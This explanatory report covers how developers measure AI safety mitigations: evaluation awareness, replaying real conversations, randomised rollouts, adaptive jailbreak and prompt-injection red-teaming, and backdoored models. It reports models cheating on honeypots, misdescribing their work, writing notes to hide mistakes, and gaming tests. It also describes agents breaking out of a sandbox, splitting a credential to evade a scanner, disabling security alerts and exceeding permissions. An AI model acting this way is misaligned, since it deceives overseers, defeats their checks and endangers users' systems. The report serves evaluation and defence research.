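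Even so, the results are a serious problem for before-and-after comparisons. Subtracting one score from another cancels out the gap only if it is the same size for both versions, and the largest and smallest gaps here differed by 27.2 points. Two versions whose gaps differed that much could show a 27-point change in the test with no change in real use. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them.

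*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports the idea that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is for. Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A safety test that looks like a test of ability could therefore make this model seem much more dangerous.

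Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an extreme example that Anthropic produced on purpose. Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated a great deal on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. It would help with such things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A test with an obvious grader would therefore overstate how often this model helps ordinary users do harm.

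### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published eight days after Hsu and Arnesen's study, reports the more familiar result that a model behaves better when told it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that the model should not take. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

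The added line also changes the comparison between the two releases. Cheating fell from 57% to 34% without the line, a relative reduction of 40%, and from 53% to 7% with it, a relative reduction of 87%. A developer whose test made its purpose obvious would have reported more than twice the relative reduction.

Hsu and Arnesen found that merely mentioning an evaluation had no significant effect. This may be compatible with the Fable 5.2 result, because the line given to Fable 5.2 also says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. The line could even work as a polite instruction not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) explicitly instructed 22 models not to cheat in cybersecurity tasks, and the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the prompts. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to the added line,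 so Fable 5.2 must differ somehow, but it may simply be better at inferring the objective from a hint.

peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and because the runs were expensive, it used the change that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments and a task on which the model was known to cheat. The post's first title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid". After a comment by Tim Hua, peralice was no longer sure that this was true and changed it.

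Across a larger set of honeypots from Goodhart Labs, where peralice works, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Other observations in the post make the low cheating rates look less impressive. Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. It also misdescribed some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first blamed the grader for marking them as cheating. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, so the improvement was mainly on recognisable traps.

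A later finding from Goodhart Labs suggests that a trap can affect the model even when it doesn't cheat. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動* describes a test in which Fable 5.2 had to solve hard sums in its head, although the tool for entering answers could also work as a calculator. The model rarely used the calculator, but it gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs when the calculator was available, compared with 6 of 19 when it wasn't. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 4%, so chance is a possible explanation. Goodhart Labs regards the behaviour as saving effort, not deliberately hiding ability. A developer that counted only cheating would have scored both sets of runs nearly the same.

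### Separating disposition from recognition

The developer wants to compare the old and new versions while both believe the same thing about their situation. It can easily make both believe they are in a test by telling them so, but this is the less useful comparison. The table shows this comparison for the earlier example, in which the model fails 1% of the time when it suspects a test.

| What the mitigation did | Failure rates when both versions know it is a test | Failure rates when neither suspects a test |
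|---|---|---|
| Made the model more suspicious | 1% to 1% | 15% to 15% |
| Made the model behave better | 1% to 1% | 15% to 3% |

Only the last column distinguishes the useless mitigation from the good one. Telling the model about the test is still a quick way to find out how much that knowledge affects each version. If the cue changes the new version's score much more than the old one's, as it did with Fable 5.2, the developer should not take the headline improvement at face value. Adding a neutral line of the same length instead, as in *WARP*, shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect. Naming a wrong objective as well as the right one, as Hsu and Arnesen did, shows whether a mistaken guess about the test raises or lowers the score.

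Keeping a model from suspecting a test is much harder. Testers can remove artificial details, but they may also have to allow for the model's mistakes. Hobbhahn describes models that were wrong about the current date and so took the correct one as a sign of a test. OpenAI's o4-mini did not accept that a model called o4 could exist, so Apollo had to rewrite a whole scenario. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

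OpenAI also says that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Comparing their scores then means comparing how the old model behaves in a situation it treats as real with how the new model behaves when it recognises a test. OpenAI replays real conversations partly because models recognise ordinary tests. This makes the problem less likely, but an inconsistent answer from a simulated tool can still reveal the test.

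An option that takes less work is to reuse the test results the developer already has. The developer can sort the cases by whether the model mentioned a test, compare the two versions within each group, and weight the groups by how common suspicion is in real use. In the row of the first table where both things were true, this would show a fall from 15% to 10% among cases without suspicion, compared with an overall fall from 12.2% to 2.8%.

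Comparing only the cases in which the model states no suspicion of a test has two weaknesses. These cases may include some in which the model suspected a test without stating it, and they may be easier or harder than the others. There are also fewer of them as suspicion becomes more common. If the new version states a suspicion in 80% of 500 cases, only 100 are left. A failure rate of 10% among those has a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 16%, which still includes the old rate of 15%.

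Suppressing awareness internally avoids some of these difficulties, provided the developer does it to both versions and compares the effect with that of suppressing an unrelated feature. If the improvement remains, recognition is unlikely to explain it. If it disappears, the developer has to check whether the steering also damaged the behaviour the mitigation was supposed to teach. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists such suppression as a remedy, along with using realistic environments and keeping information about evaluations out of training. Hobbhahn worries that any of these methods might only make awareness less visible, so a developer shouldn't judge them by how rarely the model mentions a test afterwards.

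Even a model that is convinced a test is real may behave differently in deployment, because the test may not represent the work it will do there. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a realistic test in which a model designs a company's security system, although it will be deployed for a different cybersecurity task. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested or making the test more realistic would not correct this mismatch, and the developer can find it only by looking at what the model does in real use.

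## Comparing test results with behaviour in real use

The final check on a mitigation is whether the failure rate falls among real users as much as the tests predicted. If a developer expects new training to halve the rate at which a model writes scam scripts, but the rate in real use barely changes, the training did little good, however well the model scored on the tests.

A mitigation's effect is hard to measure in real use because the developer no longer chooses the prompts. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of ordinary chats and 1% of agent tasks, and agent tasks are 10% of its use. Its overall failure rate is 0.19%. A new version halves both rates, but it is so good at agent tasks that they grow to 40% of use, and the overall rate rises to 0.23%. Comparing each kind of use separately would reveal the improvement, but the developer can only do that for changes in use that it knows about.

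Companies also change other things in the same weeks, such as filters, tools and the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the system prompt. A developer that compared the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake such variation for the effect of a mitigation.

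Complaints are a poor measure because many failures go unreported. Someone who wanted a scam script and got one won't complain, and someone the model misled may never find out. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, during its development, wrote hidden notes telling itself to conceal mistakes from users. Automated monitoring finds more failures than complaints do, but the count depends on how good the monitor is. If a company improves its monitor to catch 80% of failures instead of 50%, recorded failures will rise by 60% even if the model hasn't changed. A safer method is to use the same grader on random samples of conversations from before and after the release.

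### Staged rollouts and randomised comparisons

In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small group first, such as its own employees or 1% of users, and expands access only if nothing serious goes wrong. This limits the damage from failures that no test anticipated. A staged rollout is less useful as evidence that a mitigation worked, because the first users may be unusual. Employees, for example, rarely try to make their company's product write scam scripts.

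A randomised comparison is better evidence. The developer randomly assigns users to the model with or without the mitigation and measures both groups over the same weeks. News events, holidays and new features affect both groups alike, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the mitigation. The developer should assign people rather than conversations, because otherwise someone refused by one version could start a new conversation and reach the other. In a gradual rollout, the developer can choose the first 10% of users at random and use everyone else as the control group.

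Failures in ordinary use are rare, so these comparisons need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, the developer would have to grade about 235,000 conversations in each group, and more if each user contributes several. A large company has enough traffic for this, but a small one may not.

Using a control group also raises an ethical objection, because that group goes without a protection the developer believes in. A few weeks' delay seems acceptable when the harms are mild and the mitigation's benefits are uncertain, but it would be hard to defend if the mitigation blocked instructions for a biological weapon. Neither remedy helps a developer that wants to know the failure rate before anyone uses the model.

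### Replaying real conversations with the new model

OpenAI tries to forecast that rate with a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
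3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each one, and grades the replies. The share of replies that fail is the forecast, which it freezes.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested this on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, programmers using the API, and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not apply to those. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of failure, ranging from hateful content to lying about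 a tool's results.

Models rarely classify these replays as tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the cases in each group of traditional tests.

A developer could also use replay to study a single mitigation by running the same conversations through the model with and without it. Williams and colleagues compared only whole releases.

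### Forecasts compared with hard prompts

The main alternative in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that the company says it uses for system cards and launch decisions. These are real prompts that earlier models handled badly, so regression to the mean can make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.2 system card that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use.

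Four comparisons from Williams and colleagues' data show how much the methods' results can differ. The rates for simulation and real use are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | Releases | Failure rate on hard prompts | Simulated rate | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 37.9 to 27.6 | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 8.7% to 0.9% | 12.6 to 9.9 | 9.4 to 7.2 |
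| Other sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 26.1 to 14.3 | 35.2 to 19.7 |

Failures involving minors fell by 90% on the hard prompts but by 23% in real use, so using the test result as a forecast would have overstated the improvement almost fourfold. For violent wrongdoing, only the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change. For other sexual content, both the hard prompts and the simulation indicated an improvement, but the failure rate in real use rose by two thirds.

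Williams and colleagues looked in particular at failures whose rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of these 13 cases (92%) and hard prompts in 7 (54%). With so few cases, pooled from three releases, the difference is less certain than the percentages suggest. The two methods differed on only five cases, and although all five favoured simulation, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 6%. In three of the six cases that the hard prompts got wrong, all concerning extremism, no version failed on any hard prompt, so the test predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, simulation was right 20 times and hard prompts 16.

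Hard prompts are still useful for measuring how a model responds to difficult requests, which may matter more than its behaviour in an average conversation when the concern is a determined criminal. But they are a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

### Where the forecasts failed

OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, for example, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. Forecast and actual rates also correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would get their broad order right.

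A tougher comparison is with the assumption that failure rates will stay the same from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues had publicly registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than the rates already measured for GPT-5.2, but they found no significant improvement (p = 0.66). Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but no better on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these kinds, but can't tell before release which ones they will be.

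The team had also predicted that simulation would beat rates estimated from the hard prompts, and it did (p = 0.047). But they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation. The timing of the forecasts also calls for caution, because the team registered only the first set before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set after release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

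The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied an 85% fall, but the rate more than tripled. If OpenAI had trained the new model to stop doing this, the simulation would have made a failed mitigation look like a near-complete success.

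Other forecasts were much more accurate. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000, close to the forecast of 198.2. Assuming unchanged rates would have missed this increase. The automated audit would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Williams and colleagues call this result limited evidence because it involves only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

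### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. The model and the prompts were then the same as in real use, so any difference beyond chance came from the simulation. They also isolated the effect of the prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to prompts from its own users with its replies to prompts from GPT-5.2's users.

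The simulation caused the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, not 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. OpenAI has since fixed this difference. They also found signs that using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error caused by changes in prompts.

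Tool use is harder to reproduce because a web search gives different results a month later, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files as they were at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses. This model has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only network services.

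To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had another model judge which of two sessions was real. The model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from chance. In a similar check for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported a rate of 42%.

Replay also tests only one reply at a time, and the earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model. If the old model refused a request two messages earlier, the new model has to continue from that refusal. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Old conversations are also a poor guide when the new model can do something the old one couldn't, because nobody was asking for it yet.

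### Repeating the check at the next release

The fifth step, checking the forecast after release, distinguishes the method from an ordinary test, but a developer can easily lose the ability to do it. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to prioritise such checks in future. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomed the move from hard prompts towards real traffic but complained that changes of method made many results impossible to compare with those in earlier system cards. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old simulation running for one more release.

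OpenAI could partly check its simulation results for GPT-5.6 Sol against its own staff's use of the model as a coding agent. In simulation, the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from staff using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made forecasting easier than it would have been with only the old model's sessions.

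### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then adjusting the results to account for the extra sampling. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about dangerous germs, and the developer samples these conversations at 100 times their normal rate. It will find about 100 times as many failures in them, and can divide that count by 100 when estimating the true failure rate. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. It also can't reveal a catastrophic failure in a situation no user has yet created, so the developer still needs tests designed for severe harms.

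### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on public ones in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

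In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts made with WildChat were less accurate than those made with recent private data, but still useful. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the models' private reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

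WildChat is a much poorer guide to how agents behave. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. An outside auditor could reasonably use WildChat to compare ordinary chatbots, but not to decide whether a coding agent is safe.

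### Building tests from incidents

Some failures appear only once people start using a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access under monitoring and found behaviour that its tests had missed. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, following the benchmark's instructions. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

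OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. It then restored limited access. OpenAI says improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

That is the link a before-and-after test needs, but the claim is OpenAI's own, and the company has published little evidence for it. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. It also saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It did not report failure rates or the number of tasks for either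 period.

The replay mainly tested the monitor, so it can't show whether the training changed the model's behaviour. The quiet weeks could be due to the training, the monitor, more careful users or fewer risky tasks. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before doing any harm, but the decision to run it doesn't look minor.

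OpenAI could have made a stronger case by replaying the same situations many times with the models from before and after the training, with the monitor off and the tools simulated. It could then have reported failures per task in both the replays and real use. thezvi praised the company for pausing and for describing the incidents in detail, but argued that reducing incidents in practice would not fix a model that is still willing to get around restrictions to finish a task.

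After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built another test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test does not measure how often the models fail in real use. In a 9 September update to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

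### Fixed tests, observation and auditing agents

*How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how OpenAI now divides this work, with fixed tests tracking known failures from one model to the next. Fixed tests are the easiest way to compare two versions, but they cover only failures that someone has thought of. Hsu and Arnesen's study also showed that scores on these tests can differ greatly from behaviour in use.

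Observation during training and internal use covers a wider range of situations than tests written in advance. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and can change or pause a training run in response. It also monitors its staff's use of the models. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. A tester would probably not have thought of that case. But OpenAI's staff mostly do AI research, so what it learns from them may not apply to other users.

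Auditing agents are AI models that look for failures too rare to appear in ordinary use or too dangerous to wait for. They change a task or its setting, watch how the model under test reacts, and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. Once OpenAI confirms such a failure, it can build a fixed test for it and use that test to measure the effect of a mitigation.

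An auditing agent that finds a failure after thousands of attempts has shown that the failure is possible, but the number of attempts is a poor guide to how often users will encounter it. Estimating that frequency still requires a sample of real use. OpenAI says it plans to make auditing a core part of its safety cases, but it has not yet published rates that would let outsiders compare audit results with behaviour after release.

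## Retesting the mitigation against attackers who adapt

Determined attackers will look for a way round a new safeguard, but samples of ordinary use contain few of them. To find out how well the safeguard holds up against such attackers, the developer needs adaptive red-teaming, in which people or programs use information about the safeguard to adapt their attacks to it.

Suppose a company collects 200 jailbreaks that work on its chatbot, builds a filter to catch them, and tries them again. Only four still work, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 2%. The company then hires an expert, who studies the filter for three hours and finds a new jailbreak that works on almost every harmful request. The 2% failure rate is correct, but only for attackers who reuse the original jailbreaks.

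Keeping some of the 200 jailbreaks out of the filter's training would help only partly. Testing on those jailbreaks would show whether the filter stops attacks it wasn't trained on, but people designed them to beat the old chatbot, not the filter.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used fixed and adaptive attacks to test prompt injection defences for Gemini agents that read untrusted material such as emails. An attack succeeded if the agent sent out the user's private information. Some defences worked well against fixed attacks but much less well once the attacking programs could adapt to them. A developer that ran only the fixed attacks would have overestimated these defences.

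OpenAI ran both fixed and adaptive jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra. In the fixed test, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. In the adaptive test, automated attackers read Astra's answers and adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones it used in training, and Astra still resisted them better than earlier models did. The adaptive result is much better evidence of a general improvement than the fixed one, although OpenAI built the attackers itself, so they may miss some of the same weaknesses that its defences miss.

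### What an adaptive test has to specify

A claim that nobody broke a safeguard means little unless readers know who tried and how. The developer should set five conditions before the test, because each can change the result.

| Condition | Makes a bypass less likely | Makes a bypass more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Only what the public can read | The safeguard's design and the developer's internal policy |
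| Access | One account, which the developer may ban | Unlimited accounts and the filter's own scores |
| Time | An afternoon | Several weeks |
| Skill | A curious user | A specialist in both jailbreaks and the harmful subject |
| Success criterion | Accurate answers to nearly all the harmful requests | One harmful answer to any request |

Testers often get more help than a criminal would. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave testers at the UK's AI Security Institute its internal policy, prototypes of its biological safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. The institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it needed this kind of access to do the work.

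The extra help lets a small team find weaknesses that outsiders might take months to find. If the team fails despite that help, its failure is stronger evidence that the safeguard works. A company could object that such tests exaggerate the danger, and OpenAI says that some of the failures would have been much harder for ordinary attackers to discover. The developer can measure the effect of bans separately, for example by counting how often the testers' messages would have triggered one.

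The success criterion can matter just as much. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), 16 experts with relevant PhDs attacked the biological safeguards of an early version of the product. They made 110 submissions they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 for review. Of these 179, only 16 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided that its policy allowed the content. Deciding that the content was allowed is reasonable if the scoring was wrong, but OpenAI should have said how many cases it resolved that way, because reclassifying a failure doesn't make the product safer.

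### Attempts, budgets and expert hours

The simplest measure is success per attempt, the share of attacks that work. It suits a comparison in which both versions face the same attacks, but it describes a search for a new attack poorly because most early attempts are exploration. If an expert fails 400 times and then finds a jailbreak that works every time, the success rate of the search is about 0.25%, even though the safeguard is broken.

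Developers can also allow a set number of attempts and count the safeguard as broken if any of them works. OpenAI reports that the security company Gray Swan did this for prompt injection, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacks came from a collection that Gray Swan had gathered in competitions earlier in 2026, the test measured persistence but not adaptation to Astra's defences.

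A result for 15 attempts also doesn't reliably predict how often an attacker who makes more attempts would succeed. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would rise to about 45% within 100. If 8.5% of the scenarios were easy to break and the rest were impossible to break, the rate would stay at 8.5%. Results for smaller budgets may suggest which case is closer to the truth, but the developer has to run more attempts to be sure.

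Expert hours measure how long a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of malicious requests to the same model. This comes closest to measuring the effort an attack takes, though the risk also depends on how many people would make that effort. But if the first attacker publishes the jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

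The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. In the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards because a publicly known vulnerability still worked. In the second, developing a new universal jailbreak took more than seven hours of expert effort, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

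The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement between model generations. The institute credits extra safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of jailbreaks. That seems plausible, but the institute did not name the systems or isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

The factor of 40 is also imprecise. If each time came from a single search, and search times followed an exponential distribution (a simple model in which the chance of success is the same every hour), the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. The second system required a new jailbreak, which is further evidence of a real improvement but doesn't show its exact size.

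Other systems improved much less. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said their team took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break recent models from different companies. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and they were often much easier to find outside biology. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks, so more capable models were not reliably better protected.

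In a later test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, the institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. The drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the tests covered different kinds of misuse. Cyber requests may be harder to filter because many resemble legitimate security work.

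### Finding, fixing and testing again

The government testers also worked with developers to fix the weaknesses they found. In 2025, the UK institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the institute the updated system for further testing. The July system card therefore reported the fixes, but not how well they withstood another attack.

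In September, OpenAI reported that the work, which also covered GPT-5, had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The institute judged that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it. This is useful evidence from an outside tester, but OpenAI did not publish success rates or the hours experts spent for the first and last rounds.

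Even with those figures, the rounds would be hard to compare. Testers work faster as they learn the system, but developers usually block the easiest attacks first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. A fairer comparison would randomly assign equally skilled new testers to the old and new versions.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why testers need to attack the whole product. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When it combined them with an attack on the model, it could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but the speed of the fix doesn't show how hard the next bypass would be to find.

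Testing each layer separately can also make the whole system look stronger than it is. In tests for ChatGPT Agent, the model alone responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from expert red-teamers. On another difficult set, the monitoring model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. If the two layers failed independently at these rates, only about 2% of attacks would get past both. But an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that beat both layers and keeps using them. FAR.AI's testers found three weaknesses that let attacks past some of the product's layers, but not all. They also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure.

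Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar programme with both governments. Testers attacked several versions of the company's filters, before and after deployment. They also received models with different levels of protection, from none to full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on a weaker version and then see which safeguards stopped it. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of patching the single attack.

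To tell a patch from a deeper repair, the retest should include the original attack, variations on it by someone who didn't work on the fix, and a new search with a full budget. Anthropic did not publish results that would allow this comparison, but it reported that the government testers had recently used an automated system to develop another universal jailbreak, which suggests that the repairs so far had not been enough.

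The retest of GPT-5.5 was incomplete for a different reason. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The institute showed that the earlier safeguards had failed but could not tell whether the updated ones worked. OpenAI is now working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could make test results easier to compare.

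### Constitutional Classifiers

The Anthropic filters that the governments attacked were versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what the chatbot may discuss. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a relative reduction of 95%.

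The 95% reduction did not measure how long the filter would last against people who could adapt their attacks. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more usable version online for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

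Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first screens every exchange with a check that uses little compute, then sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. During 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

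That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the successor is stronger than the version Anthropic put online in 2025. If testers still found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The two groups of testers may also have differed in skill.

### When the attacker can retrain the model

A company's filters do not protect a model that people download, so the only protection left is the refusals the model learned in training. The UK AI Security Institute notes that attackers can remove these refusals cheaply, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls. The tester therefore also has to train the model further, as an attacker would, because a test that uses only prompts leaves out one of the easiest attacks.

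To measure a mitigation, the developer can give the old and new models the same harmful training and test them at regular intervals. Any small model will probably comply with harmful requests eventually, so the tester should measure how much training that takes. The tester should also check whether the model's answers are accurate. The institute reports early evidence that removing harmful material from the original training data can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills, but it isn't yet clear how well this works in practice.

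*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt test can miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained an altered version of each of three small downloadable models to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply when they made a particular small change to the model's internal activity.

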